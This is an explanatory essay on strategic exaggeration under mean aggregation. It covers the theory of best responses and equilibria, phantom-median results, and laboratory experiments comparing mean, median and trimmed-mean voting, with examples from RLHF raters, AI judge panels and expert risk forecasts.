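# Exaggeration when reports are averaged: incentives and remedies for raters, experts and AI agents

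## What does it mean to exaggerate when reports are averaged?

People often combine several estimates of the same thing, whether from people or AI systems, by taking the average. Changing any one estimate changes the average, so someone who cares about the result can sometimes bring it closer to what they want by reporting a more extreme figure than the one they believe. Researchers in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences or judgments into one decision, treat this as a form of strategic voting.

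*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three evaluators score a chatbot's answer from 0 to 10. One thinks the answer deserves a 3 and suspects that the other two will each give it a 6. If all three are honest, the average is (3 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 5. If the first evaluator reports 0 instead, the average drops to (0 + 6 + 6) / 3 = 4, which is closer to the 3 that this evaluator thinks is right. Bringing the average down to 3 would take a score of −3, but the scale stops at 0. The median, which is the middle score when the three are put in order, is 6 in both cases, so reporting 0 would not change the result if the median were used.

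A reporter is anyone whose figure enters the average. The reporter's belief is the estimate they actually hold, the report is the estimate they state, and the target is the value they want the average to take. In the example the belief is 3, the report is 0 and the target is 3. The target can differ from the belief. A security expert might think that an attack has a 5% chance of success and still want the panel to publish 20%, because a frightening number brings in money for defences. *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) bases its theory of exaggeration on targets alone. Each reporter in the model suffers a loss of (x̂ − t)², where x̂ is the average and t is that reporter's target. The loss does not depend on the correct answer, and t can even lie outside the scale.

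### Where overseers average reports

For the summer 2026 edition of the *AI Safety Index*, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale technological risks, had seven experts assess nine AI companies on 37 indicators. The final grades are averages of the experts' assessments, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. The index converts letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F. If all seven assessments count equally, a reviewer who gives a company an F instead of a C lowers its average by 2/7, or about 0.29 of a grade point.

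People's ratings also shape AI systems directly, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people say which they prefer or score each one. Developers then fit a reward model that predicts those judgments and scores new answers, and they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. Conitzer and colleagues explain that the usual methods assume one true reward function behind everybody's judgments, plus noise, so fitting the reward model merges the views of people who disagree without anyone choosing a rule for merging them.

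The merging is easy to miss because there may be no visible average. The experiments in *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models, draw on a dataset with four judgments for each pair of answers, supplied by a pool of 227 annotators. For training, the experimenters picked one of the four at random to imitate typical RLHF data. Each comparison then carries one person's opinion, and the pooling happens inside the model, across thousands of comparisons.

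AI systems now serve as raters too. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues (2026) tested ten AI models on cases from a South African public hospital. They needed more than 10,000 evaluations, far more than their specialists could supply, so they had three models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic score each diagnosis from 1 to 5 and took the mean. They saw no clear advantage in using the median because the three models' scores were so close. The choice matters more in *DLawBench* (2026), a test of legal consultation by AI, which uses the median of three AI judges so that one unusually strict or lenient judge does not set the score. Taking the mean instead would have changed more than half of the panel scores by over 0.05 on the two parts of the test that require the most professional judgment.

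The remaining case is expert forecasts of AI risk. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how far AI would help criminals who attack smaller firms with ransomware. The experts estimated quantities such as the number of attackers, the chance that each step of an attack succeeds and the damage done. They first worked alone, then discussed their figures and reasons in an online workshop before giving final estimates. The simulation that combines these estimates draws on each expert equally often, so the mean of the pooled result is the simple average of the nine experts' means. The estimates had such a long upper tail that this mean was above the 75th percentile of the simulated outcomes. A few very high values can raise an average this much, whatever the experts' reasons for giving them.

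### Exaggeration and its honest look-alikes

A reporter exaggerates when their report goes beyond what they believe, usually away from what the others are likely to say. The evaluator who believes 3 and writes 0 does this. An evaluator who believes 3 and writes 5 to fit in also misreports, but toward what the others are likely to say.

An evaluator holds their ground when they keep the same report from one round to the next. Suppose an evaluator honestly writes 3, sees two 6s, and writes 3 again. There may be nothing wrong with that, since the other two may have missed an error in the answer. But if the two 6s persuaded the evaluator that the answer deserves about 4.5, repeating the 3 is exaggeration, because the report is now further from the other reports than the evaluator's belief is.

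Sincere overconfidence is different because the reporter believes the report. Murray and colleagues looked for it among their nine experts. Each expert gave a best guess together with a highest and a lowest plausible value, and the researchers asked whether experts who stood further from the group's mean also gave wider ranges, as someone who took the disagreement seriously would. They measured this with a rank correlation, on which 1 would mean that an expert's range always widened as the distance from the group grew. The nine scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Murray and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that some experts may be consistently over- or underconfident. That reading seems natural, since they advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, which leaves experts little to gain by distorting them. But the measure can't confirm it, because an expert could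 give a narrow range far from the group either out of overconfidence or to look sure.

A strict rater can also appear to exaggerate. The three AI judges in the hospital study scored diagnoses about one point lower on the five-point scale than panels of human specialists. Bassett and colleagues corrected for this by fitting a curve from each judge's scores to the specialists' scores. They also looked for judges favouring diagnoses from their own model, which would have hinted at steering, and found none. This kind of correction works while a judge's strictness stays constant, but it would help much less with a reporter who chooses each score based on what the others are expected to say.

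Some raters may have no settled belief to exaggerate. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares annotators who rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The more consistent half gave ratings about 13 points higher, on average, than the less consistent half. Excluding the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so an overseer could not have screened for it in advance. An odd rating is therefore weak evidence that the rater was being strategic, unless the overseer also knows something about what the rater stood to gain.

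### What the reporter wants

The evaluator in the opening example wants to steer the result. So do the office workers in *Trimming Extreme Opinions in Preference Aggregation* (Louis, Núñez and Xefteris, 2019), whose air conditioner runs at the mean of everyone's requests. A worker who wants 20 degrees and expects colleagues to ask for 24 has a reason to request 16. No temperature is correct here, and the worker's "belief" is the temperature they would honestly ask for.

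When a reporter is scored on personal accuracy, the average does not affect the reward. The training method in *Judging with Confidence* (2025) scores AI judges this way. The judge gives a probability that a rater would prefer one answer to another, and training rewards it under either a logarithmic score or the Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. "Accuracy" means agreement with whatever the scorer treats as the outcome. In these experiments, the outcomes were preference labels from another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

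Contests look similar but reward people differently. At a country fair near Plymouth, 800 people paid sixpence each to guess the weight of an ox, and the best guess won the meat, according to the magazine Vice. An entrant had to come closer than every rival to win, so a good guess could still earn nothing. An entrant who expected the crowd to cluster around one weight might have had a better chance of winning by guessing slightly above or below it, where fewer rivals would guess, even if this increased the expected error.

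The last motive, wanting the group to be right, does not guarantee honest reports either. In the classic example of a jury, if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and votes sincerely, a majority of a large enough jury will almost certainly reach the correct verdict. But as Louis and colleagues recall, Austen-Smith and Banks replied in 1996 that sincere voting is rarely rational in such a setting, even when every juror wants the correct verdict. The same can happen with averages. Suppose the evaluator who believes in a 3 thinks the other two have overlooked the same factual error. The evaluator reports 0, as before, but this time the report brings the overseer's average closer to the score the answer deserves, provided the evaluator is right about the error.

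In game theory, a reporter's best response is the report that serves them best, given what the others report. If two evaluators report 6, the best response of another who wants an average of 3 is 0. Suppose the other two really do want an average of 6 and expect the 0. If each of them reports 9, the average is (0 + 9 + 9) / 3 = 6, exactly what they want, and the first evaluator cannot lower it because 0 is the bottom of the scale. These reports form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no reporter can gain by changing only their own report. The first evaluator is worse off than if all three had reported honestly, which would have produced an average of 5.

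A rule is strategy-proof if no reporter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. The average is not strategy-proof, but Conitzer and colleagues note that the median is, provided that reporters care only about bringing the result close to their own honest rating. The median may not prevent misreporting by people with other motives, such as entrants in the ox contest, who have no interest in the median of the guesses.

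### Galton's complaint, and why averages survive it

Francis Galton, the English statistician who wrote up the ox contest, objected to averages in a February 1907 letter to *Nature* entitled "One Vote, One Value". Karl Pearson's biography, *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, describes the cases Galton had in mind: a jury fixing damages and a committee deciding how much money to grant. Galton thought each member ought to have equal authority, but the average gives "a voting power to 'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness", as Pearson quotes him in the chapter *Statistical Investigations*.

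In a group of n reporters, moving one report by a distance d moves the average by exactly d/n, however extreme the report already is. Galton's cranks need not be strategic, since a juror who sincerely believes in absurd damages moves the average as much as one who only pretends to. Galton preferred the median because a majority of voters would reject any other figure as too high or too low, and Galton (1907) defended this position again in a later letter to the same journal. *Author Misreads Expert Re Crowds*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, points out that Galton gave the mean for the ox contest only in answer to a question and never argued for it. Popular accounts nevertheless often cite the contest as a triumph of averaging.

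More than a century later, the average is still the usual choice. Li and colleagues list paper reviews, students' ratings of their teachers and engineers' risk assessments among the places where it prevails, and they think people often choose it knowing its drawbacks. The average is easy to explain. More elaborate versions of the median add made-up votes to the real ones, which few officials would want to defend in public.

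Accuracy is the more important reason. When reports are honest and their errors independent, the errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of reporters. Pearson's biography acknowledges that the median usually has a larger chance error than the average, which had discouraged statisticians from using it on careful measurements. But the benefit of pooling depends on independence, and AI judges often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a test of nine AI judges from seven model families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their majority vote did no better than the best single judge, or only barely better. More refined ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine judges with independent errors. The test used votes, but shared errors don't cancel in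 an average either.

Averaging also lets a minority of evaluators influence the result. In the three-evaluator example, the honest report of 3 lowers the average from 6 to 5 but leaves the median at 6. Li and colleagues note that some policymakers want outliers to have that influence even if it encourages cheating. They add that when the stakes are high, organisers often adjust the average instead of replacing it, as figure skating does by dropping extreme scores.

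## How far does it pay to exaggerate if you want to move the average?

Suppose every reporter has a target for the average and cares about nothing else. Lying has no downside for them, and nobody checks their reports. We can then use a little algebra to find the report that serves each of them best.

### The best response

Let n be the number of reporters, t one reporter's target and S the sum of the other reports. If this reporter states x, the average is (x + S)/n. Setting the average equal to t and solving for x gives

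x = nt − S.

For the evaluator who wanted an average of 3 while two others reported 6, the formula gives −3, which is off the scale. Whenever that happens, the best response is to report the nearer end of the scale.

Another way to write the formula is x = t + (n − 1)(t − m), where m is the mean of the other reports. The exaggeration is the gap between the target and that mean, multiplied by the number of other reporters. The office worker who wants 20 degrees and expects requests of 24 should ask for 16 if there is one colleague, but for 20 − 9 × 4 = −16 if there are nine. Each request has less weight in a bigger office, so it has to be more extreme to move the average by the same amount.

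Renault and Trannoy (2003), in *Protecting Minorities through the Average Voting Rule*, derive the same response for taxpayers who choose how to split their taxes between two public uses, such as two school systems. The final split is the average of their choices, weighted by how much tax each pays. Suppose instead that all n people count equally, the scale runs from 0 to 1, and the other reports sum to S. One person can then move the average to any point between S/n and (S + 1)/n. Someone whose target is below that range should report 0, and someone whose target is above it should report 1. The range covers a fifth of the scale in a group of five but a hundredth in a group of a hundred, so few people in a large group can get exactly the average they want.

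### Why nearly everyone goes to an end of the scale

If the others are strategic too, S is a sum of exaggerated reports. Li and colleagues prove that when all the targets differ, everyone except possibly one reporter chooses the top or bottom of the scale in any Nash equilibrium.

Two people with different targets cannot both report strictly inside the scale in equilibrium. Suppose Ana reports 0.3 and Ben reports 0.6. Ana can move her report in either direction, so she would gain by reporting slightly more if the average were below her target, and slightly less if it were above. In equilibrium she cannot gain by changing her report, so the average must equal her target. By the same argument it must also equal Ben's target, which is impossible because their targets differ.

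The two evaluators who each reported 9 on a ten-point scale, against a rival's 0, could both stop short of 10 only because they shared a target average of 6. Reports of 8 and 10 would have produced the same average.

By the same reasoning, anyone whose target is above the equilibrium average reports the top of the scale, and anyone whose target is below it reports the bottom. Otherwise they could move the average closer to their target by exaggerating more.

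Li and colleagues show that such an equilibrium always exists. They construct a single function of all the reports, which for equal weights is

φ = x̂² − (2/n)(t₁x₁ + t₂x₂ + … + tₙxₙ),

where x̂ is the average. When one reporter changes a report, φ changes by exactly as much as that reporter's own loss. At the lowest value of φ, then, nobody can reduce their loss alone, and a continuous function on a bounded scale always has a lowest value.

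Renault and Trannoy also prove that the equilibrium average is unique. As a candidate average rises, the number of reporters who want a higher one falls or stays the same, and so does the average that everyone's reports would produce. The candidate and the resulting average can therefore be equal at only one value.

The person whose report falls between the ends of the scale gets the average they want. Louis and colleagues give an example with targets 0, 0, 0.3, 0.36 and 1. In equilibrium the first three people report 0 and the last reports 1. The person who wants 0.36 has to report more than twice that, 5 × 0.36 − 1 = 0.8, to bring the average to (0.8 + 1)/5 = 0.36.

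### Where the average ends up

Another case from Louis and colleagues has five people with targets 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85. If they are honest, the average is 0.39. In equilibrium they report 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives 0.40. The best-response formula confirms that nobody wants to change:

| Target | Sum of the other reports | 5 × target − sum | Best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | −1.75 | 0 |
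| 0.15 | 2 | −1.25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 0.65 | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| 0.85 | 1 | 3.25 | 1 |

A shortcut gives the same result. When five people each report 0 or 1, the average can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The shortcut treats the four values between 0 and 1, which economists call phantom points, as the targets of four extra people. Renault and Trannoy prove that the equilibrium average is the median of the real targets and the phantom points. Here the nine numbers in order are 0.05, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.4, 0.6, 0.65, 0.8 and 0.85, so the median is 0.4.

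For n equally weighted reporters, the phantom points are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to (n − 1)/n. Counting shows why the formula works. Suppose k reporters have targets above the equilibrium average and everyone reports 0 or 1, so the average is k/n. Then k targets and n − 1 − k phantom points lie above the average, a total of n − 1 numbers. The other n − k targets and the k − 1 smaller phantom points lie below it, which is also n − 1 numbers, so k/n is the median. If one reporter instead reports a value strictly between 0 and 1, the average equals that person's target, which lies between k/n and (k + 1)/n. That target again has n − 1 numbers on each side, so it is the median.

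*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) points out that each phantom point is the honest average of a group whose members all want either 0 or 1. For example, 2/5 is the average when two people want 1 and three want 0. Nobody in that group has room to exaggerate. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a rule that directly takes the median of people's reports and fixed phantom points is strategy-proof.

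The phantom points are spread evenly over the scale, so they pull the result toward the middle. In the five-person case, the median target is 0.25 and the equilibrium average is 0.40. With equal weights, the equilibrium average is never further from one half than the median target is. Renault and Trannoy see this as a possible advantage, because two people with high targets would have no influence on a majority vote but can have some under averaging.

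The pull toward the middle could be a problem in forecasts of rare events. Suppose ten experts are estimating the chance of a disaster. One wants the panel to publish 20%, and the other nine want various figures between 1% and 9%, with a mean of 5%. Honest reports of these targets would average 6.5%. In equilibrium the first expert reports 100% and the other nine report 0%, so the panel publishes 10%. The nine would all like a lower number, but they can't report less than 0%.

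A cap on reports can limit this kind of power. Renault and Trannoy note that Spain and Italy cap the share of income tax that people may direct to the church. If the five people above could report no more than 0.5, the top two would together add only 0.2 to the average. The person with a target of 0.25 could then bring the average to 0.25 by reporting 0.25. But the cap would also prevent the average from exceeding 0.5, even if all five wanted 0.9.

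### A similar average from much poorer reports

The honest and strategic averages in the five-person case differ by only 0.01, but the strategic reports lose almost all the information in the honest ones. An overseer who sees 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and knows that the reporters are strategic can tell that three targets are below 0.4 and two are above it, but not whether someone who reported 0 wants 0.05 or 0.25, or how strongly the group disagrees.

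The close match between the averages is also partly luck. The reports, and so the strategic average of 0.40, would stay the same if the three low targets were anywhere below 0.4 and the two high ones anywhere above it. But the honest average could be as low as 0.16, with three people at 0 and two just above 0.4, or as high as 0.64, with three just below 0.4 and two at 1.

Renault and Trannoy turn this observation into a general limit for large groups. If the equilibrium average is y, a share y of the group has targets above y and reports 1. The honest average is lowest when those people want barely more than y and everyone else wants 0, which gives y × y = y². It is highest when they all want 1 and everyone else wants almost y, which gives y + (1 − y)y = 2y − y². Turning the two inequalities round shows that if the honest average is μ, the strategic average must lie between

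1 − √(1 − μ) and √μ.

Exaggeration can shift the average by at most 0.25, which happens when an honest average of 0.25 or 0.75 becomes a strategic average of 0.5. When the honest average is 0.5, the strategic average stays between about 0.29 and 0.71, so the distortion is at most about 0.21. The median of honest targets could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, so by this measure the average of exaggerated reports can represent the group's average view better than the median of honest reports.

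That comparison concerns the worst case, and the median may still do better for a particular group. Renault and Trannoy describe a population in which 60% of people have targets spread evenly between 0 and 0.4 and the other 40% all want 0.4. The honest average is 0.28 and the median is about 0.33, but the strategic average is 0.4. An overseer who needs only one number may be able to tolerate errors of this size, but exaggeration is a much bigger problem if the overseer also wants to know who believes what or how much the experts disagree.

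### When reporters do not know each other's targets

So far, every reporter has known the others' targets, but raters and experts on a panel rarely do. Li and colleagues also study reporters who know only their own target and the distribution from which the other targets are drawn. With a squared loss, the formula for the best response is the same, except that the expected sum of the other reports replaces the actual sum.

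Reporters with less weight in the average exaggerate more. Within the limits of the scale, a report rises by 1 divided by the reporter's weight for each unit increase in their target. Each of five equal reporters has a weight of 1/5, so someone whose target is 0.01 higher reports 0.05 more.

Li and colleagues solve the case in which every target between 0 and 1 is equally likely. By symmetry, each of the other four reports has an expected value of 0.5, so a reporter's best response is 5t − 4 × 0.5 = 5t − 2. Anyone with a target of 0.4 or less reports 0, and anyone with a target of 0.6 or more reports 1. Between these values the report rises steeply, from 0.25 for a target of 0.45 to 0.75 for a target of 0.55. Apart from those with targets of 0 or 1, only a person with a target of exactly 0.5 reports it honestly. With five reporters, 80% of possible targets lead to a report of 0 or 1. With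 ten equal reporters the share is 90%, and with a hundred it is 99%.

Not knowing the other targets therefore does little to reduce exaggeration. The five people with targets 0.05, 0.15, 0.25, 0.65 and 0.85 would send the same reports as before.

This result depends on people's targets being independent. If targets tend to be high or low together, someone with a high target expects high reports from the others and needs to exaggerate less. Raters who judge the same answer often agree somewhat, so the 80% figure probably overstates how much they would exaggerate, even if they were purely strategic.

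Li and colleagues consider people who want to push the average as far as possible in one direction. These people don't need to know what the others will report. For example, a cybersecurity expert who wants the published risk to be as high as possible should report the maximum whatever the rest of the panel says.

French firms provide some evidence of extreme reports outside the laboratory. They pay a training tax, which they may divide among schools and training programmes. According to Renault and Trannoy, firms typically give it all to one institution, and small firms are especially likely to do so. That fits the prediction that people with less weight exaggerate more. But dividing a small payment is a nuisance, so firms that aren't acting strategically might do the same. Laboratory groups offer a cleaner test. In the experiment by Louis and colleagues, most reports under simple averaging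 were at the ends of the scale.

### One strategist among honest reporters

Many reporters never think about strategy. If only one does, and the scale is bounded, that reporter can move the average by at most the scale's range divided by the number of reporters. With three AI judges scoring from 1 to 5, as in the hospital study, one judge could move the mean by at most 4/3 of a point. With a hundred judges, the limit would be 0.04. The shifts add up when several strategists push in the same direction, so ten out of a hundred could move the mean by up to 0.4.

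The limit is usually smaller in practice because an honest report lies between the ends of the scale. The evaluator whose honest score is 3 can lower a three-person average by only 1 point, although the full range divided by 3 is 3.33.

On an unbounded scale, one strategist can produce any average. Estimates of damage or the number of attackers have no natural ceiling, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose nine experts are estimating the damage from a cyberattack, and eight honestly say $1 million. If the ninth wants the average to be $5 million, the formula gives a report of 9 × 5 − 8 = 37, or $37 million.

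Two strategists with different targets can't reach a stable pair of reports on such a scale. If one wants an average of 3 and the other wants 6, the first is satisfied only when their reports add up to 6, and the second only when they add up to 12, so at least one of them always wants to change their report. Rausser, Simon and Zhao (2015), in *Rational exaggeration and counter-exaggeration in information aggregation games*, call this a tug-of-war and prove that, in their version of the averaging game, only limits on the reports can end it.

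### When lying has a cost

The models above ignore any discomfort or risk that comes with lying. Adding even a small cost changes the effect of group size. Suppose that a reporter whose honest figure is t pays a cost of c(x − t)² for reporting x, on top of the squared distance between the average and t. If the other reports have a mean of m, the best exaggeration becomes

x − t = (n − 1)(t − m)/(1 + cn²).

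When c is 0, this is the earlier formula. If c is 0.01, an error in one's own report hurts only a hundredth as much as an equal error in the average. With a gap t − m of 0.1, the best exaggeration in a group of five then falls only slightly, from 0.4 to 0.32. In a group of a hundred it is about 0.1, and in a group of a thousand about 0.01. Larger groups give people a reason to exaggerate more when c is 0, but when c is 0.01, people in a very large group stay close to honest because exaggerating makes their own report less accurate and barely moves the average.

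People who exaggerate also risk being caught. An overseer who sees reports cluster at the two extremes has reason to be suspicious, although a truly polarised group would produce the same pattern. In finance, the penalties have been serious. LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, was a trimmed mean of banks' estimates of what it would cost them to borrow, and the banks had a stake in the result. Rausser and colleagues recall that charges of manipulation against these banks ended in huge settlements.

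The threat of detection may hide exaggeration without removing it. Suppose raters score an answer from 0 to 10, and nobody would believe a score below 2 or above 8. Strategic raters can then treat 2 and 8 as the ends of the scale, and by the earlier argument nearly all of them will report one or the other. These scores distort the average less than 0s and 10s would, but they are much harder to recognise as lies.

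### When reporters partly want the truth

Rausser and colleagues relax the assumption that reporters share no interest in the right answer. In one of their examples, each member of a faculty committee investigates one aspect of a job candidate, such as research or teaching. All the members want the final rating to reflect the true average of these qualities, but each also has a known bias for or against the candidate. A member with bias k wants the rating to equal the true average plus k.

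In this model, a member's best overstatement is n times their own bias plus an amount that offsets the net understatement they expect from everyone else. Rausser and colleagues call this second part counter-exaggeration.

The second part can be much larger than the first. Suppose three members score from 0 to 10, with every true score equally likely. One wants the result to be 0.3 too high, one wants it to be 0.3 too low, and the third has no bias. With these numbers, the formulas give an equilibrium in which the third member is honest, the first adds about 4.2 points to the true score and the second subtracts about 4.2, unless they reach an end of the scale first. Only 0.9 of each biased member's 4.2 points comes from their own bias, and the other 3.3 offset the opponent's exaggeration.

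Neither side gains from this. Their distortions cancel on average, so the expected result is still the true average. But the result is less accurate than it would be with honest reports, because the first member reports 10 whether the true score is 7 or 9. All three would be better off if they could commit to honesty.

Still, a shared interest preserves more information than fixed targets do. Away from the ends of the scale, a committee member who finds one more point of quality reports one more point. With fixed targets and three equal reporters, a target one point higher raises the report by three points, so reports reach the ends much sooner. This is because each member's finding makes up only a third of the true average that the members care about. An overseer who knew the biases could subtract the constant overstatement from any report that had not reached an end. Rausser and colleagues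 assume that the overseer simply averages the reports, because many institutions' rules require it.

They also find that in symmetric groups like this one, a biased investigator is better than none, as long as the bias is small enough that the report still varies with what the investigator finds. For example, if nobody has looked into the candidate's teaching, adding a biased member who does so improves the result.

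In the symmetric version of the model, allowing only moderate scores to reduce the distortion never helps. Once the scale covers every possible true score, extending it makes biased members exaggerate by exactly that much more but leaves nobody better or worse off. A scale too short to cover the true scores loses information that even the honest member would have supplied.

Restricted scales look better in other models. In Grüner and Kiel's *Collective decisions with interdependent valuations*, each person's private information affects what everyone wants, but mainly what they want themselves. Rausser and colleagues explain that people in this model exaggerate to influence the decision-maker, but not to cancel each other's exaggerations. Before receiving any information they are all alike, and in equilibrium each can expect to get the result they want. Rosar's *Continuous decisions by a committee*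 (2015) studies a similar mixture of private information and partly shared interests. If the information is uniformly distributed and the designer chooses the best set of allowed reports, the average serves the group better than the median for any number of people and any degree of shared interest.

The scale an overseer should choose therefore depends on why the reporters disagree. If they start out alike and differ only in what they have learned, a well-chosen limit on reports may improve the average. If they start with known and opposing biases, the scale should at least cover every honest answer.

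## Do people exaggerate when their reports are averaged?

Theory predicts that if people care only about steering the average, nearly all of them will report the top or bottom of the scale. But real people may not work out their best report, or may dislike lying. Experimenters can test the prediction in the laboratory by assigning each person a target, paying them more when the result lands near it, and comparing their report with the target. Outside the laboratory, researchers can't see people's targets, so they have to look for indirect signs of exaggeration.

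### Five people choosing one number

Louis and colleagues recruited 135 students at the University of Cyprus and put them in groups of five. Each group had to choose a whole number from 1 to 100. Every member had a different target and earned 100 points minus the distance between that target and the group's number, so someone with a target of 30 earned 90 points if the group ended up at 40. Ten randomly chosen rounds counted toward payment, at €1 for every 80 points. Including a €5 participation fee, students earned about €15 on average.

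Forty-five students played under each of three rules. One rule took the mean of the five votes, another took the median, and the third took a trimmed mean, which dropped the highest and lowest votes and averaged the other three. Sessions ran for 80 rounds, except for one median session that a technical fault cut to 76. The experimenters reshuffled the groups after every round, so students had little chance to make deals or take revenge.

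The set-up made it easy to vote strategically. Everyone could see all five targets. For at least 20 seconds, students could change their votes while watching the other votes, the current result and the points it would earn them. The round then closed at an unpredictable moment within the next five seconds, so nobody could count on making the last change. Students could find their best response without algebra, by raising or lowering their vote until their points stopped rising.

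Under the mean, most votes ended up at one end of the scale. The average distances, in points, were as follows:

| Rule | Group result to equilibrium prediction | Group result to honest result | Individual vote to own target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.63 | 8.45 | 20.28 |
| Trimmed mean | 6.30 | 9.41 | 19.53 |
| Median | 2.30 | 2.30 | 12.54 |

Group results under the mean were closer to the equilibrium prediction than to the result of honest voting. Louis and colleagues also fitted the group results as a weighted combination of the two predictions, and the best fit gave 77% of the weight to equilibrium and 23% to honesty. They write that this regression covers the mean and median groups, but they must have meant the mean and trimmed-mean groups, because the two predictions are identical under the median and a regression couldn't separate them.

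The 77% describes group results, not the share of students who exaggerated. In a group of five, a single honest voter can pull the mean almost 16 points away from the equilibrium. A sizeable minority of votes fell between the ends of the scale, more than the theory allows. Some of those voters may have been honest, while others may have run out of time or misjudged how the rest would vote.

When votes were averaged, the typical vote was 20 points from the voter's target. The result was only about 8 points from the average that honest votes would have given, because exaggerations in opposite directions partly cancel.

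The differences between the rules may be larger in this experiment than in most real groups. When the median target is near the middle of the scale, all three rules should give about the same result, so Louis and colleagues picked 240 sets of targets for which at least two of the rules should differ. That was a sensible way to test the theory, but an overseer can't use the distances to estimate how much the choice of rule would matter for a typical panel.

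### When the best report is hard to find

Few real panels show members a running total of what each possible report would earn them. Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems*, set a harder task. They had 120 participants, mainly students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology in Germany, work in groups of five to divide 100 units of money among three public projects. Each participant had an ideal division and earned 200 points if the group's division matched it exactly. The reward fell steeply as the group's division moved away from that ideal. If one project got 10 units too many and another 10 too few, the participant earned about 42 points.

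Half of the groups used the mean of their members' proposals. With each set of ideals, they played five rounds in which members knew only their own ideal, and later three in which members could see everyone's. After each round, members learned the resulting division but not who had proposed what.

Under the mean, honest proposals soon became rare. In the rounds without information about other people's ideals, 21% of proposals in the first round matched the proposer's ideal exactly, but only 2% did by the fifth. These figures leave out the one position in which honesty was the equilibrium strategy. Over all rounds, about 36% of proposals matched the equilibrium exactly, and 49% were exact or within 10% of it.

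It was easier to see that an honest proposal was not the most profitable one than to work out which proposal was. For most participants, the equilibrium proposal was to give the whole budget to their favorite project. But this would not work for one set of ideals, in which all five people wanted the third project to get between 55 and 70 of the 100 units. If they had all proposed giving it everything, it would have received more than any of them wanted. In equilibrium, three of them do propose that, while one of the others proposes giving all 100 units to the first project and the other proposes giving them all to the second, though each wants only 30 for that project. The resulting division is 20, 20 and 60.

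Only 11% of proposals for this set of ideals matched the equilibrium, but 28% were the best response to the other members' proposals in the previous round. Participants could work out that response from the previous result and their own previous proposal. A test that counted only equilibrium play would therefore have missed some people who were acting strategically.

Participants were honest less often, and matched the equilibrium more often, once they could see everyone's ideals. But those rounds always came after the rounds without this information, so practice may explain part of the change. *Voting over Resource Allocation*, Rollmann's doctoral thesis behind the study, reports that strategic voting became more common both with repetition and with more information. Even without knowing the others' ideals, nearly all participants had stopped being honest by the fifth round.

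In an earlier experiment with a simpler decision, Marchese and Montefiori (2011, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*) assigned people preferences about the quantity of a single public good and set that quantity at the mean of their votes. Puppe and Rollmann consider their findings well in line with that experiment, in that many people understand how to manipulate a mean, at least when the best vote is the extreme nearest to what they want.

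### Votes under a trimmed mean or a median

Someone might vote for an extreme out of confusion or because a big number feels forceful, but neither motive depends much on how the experimenters combine the votes. The groups in Cyprus faced the same targets under all three rules, so a difference in their votes between rules is evidence that they were responding to the incentives.

The difference was clearest among people who held the middle target in their group. Under the median, they can get exactly what they want by voting honestly, as long as the others vote on their own sides of that target. Their votes differed from their targets by an average of 2.8 points under the median, compared with 17 points under the mean.

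The votes of people with the highest and lowest targets, however, missed their targets by 18.6 points under the median, almost the same as the 18.7 points under the mean. Exaggerating did not hurt them, because someone with a target above the median can vote for any number above the median without changing the result. The median therefore gave a reliable group result, but an overseer could not have relied on the individual votes to learn what each person wanted.

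Trimming did little to make votes more honest. The average vote was 19.5 points from the voter's target under trimming and 20.3 under the plain mean, a difference Louis and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Some members exaggerated slightly less. The average distance fell from 17.0 to 14.3 points for people with the middle target, and from 18.7 to 16.8 for those with the highest and lowest targets. The other two members of each group showed no clear change.

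Trimming brought the group results closer to the median target than the mean did, but it also moved them further from the centre of the scale, which its users might not expect. The average distance from the centre was 20.3 points with trimming and 15.6 with the mean. *Trimming extreme reports in preference aggregation* (Louis, Nuñez and Xefteris, 2023), the journal version of the study, adds that trimming raised the average payoff but lowered the payoff of the worst-off member.

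The other half of the groups in Karlsruhe used the normalised median. Taking the median separately for each project can leave part of the budget unspent or exceed it. If the medians are 10, 10 and 60, for example, 20 units of a 100-unit budget are left over. The normalised median scales all three up in proportion, to 12.5, 12.5 and 75.

This scaling makes a subtle manipulation possible. In one set of ideals, honest proposals led to this result, but one member wanted 20, 20 and 60. If that member proposed 35, 35 and 30 instead, the medians would become 10, 10 and 30, and doubling them to use up the budget would give the member's ideal of 20, 20 and 60. None of the participants in such a position found this manipulation.

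Even so, only 19% of proposals under the normalised median were honest. This was three times the share under the mean, but surprisingly low given that honesty was an equilibrium strategy in 18 of the 20 positions Puppe and Rollmann designed. About 60% of proposals were best responses to honest proposals from everyone else, yet most of these were not honest. Like the people with extreme targets in Cyprus, many participants could misreport without hurting themselves. Some wrote in a questionnaire that they had tried to irritate the others. Puppe and Rollmann note that Block's 2014 doctoral thesis found similar insincerity in one-dimensional votes.

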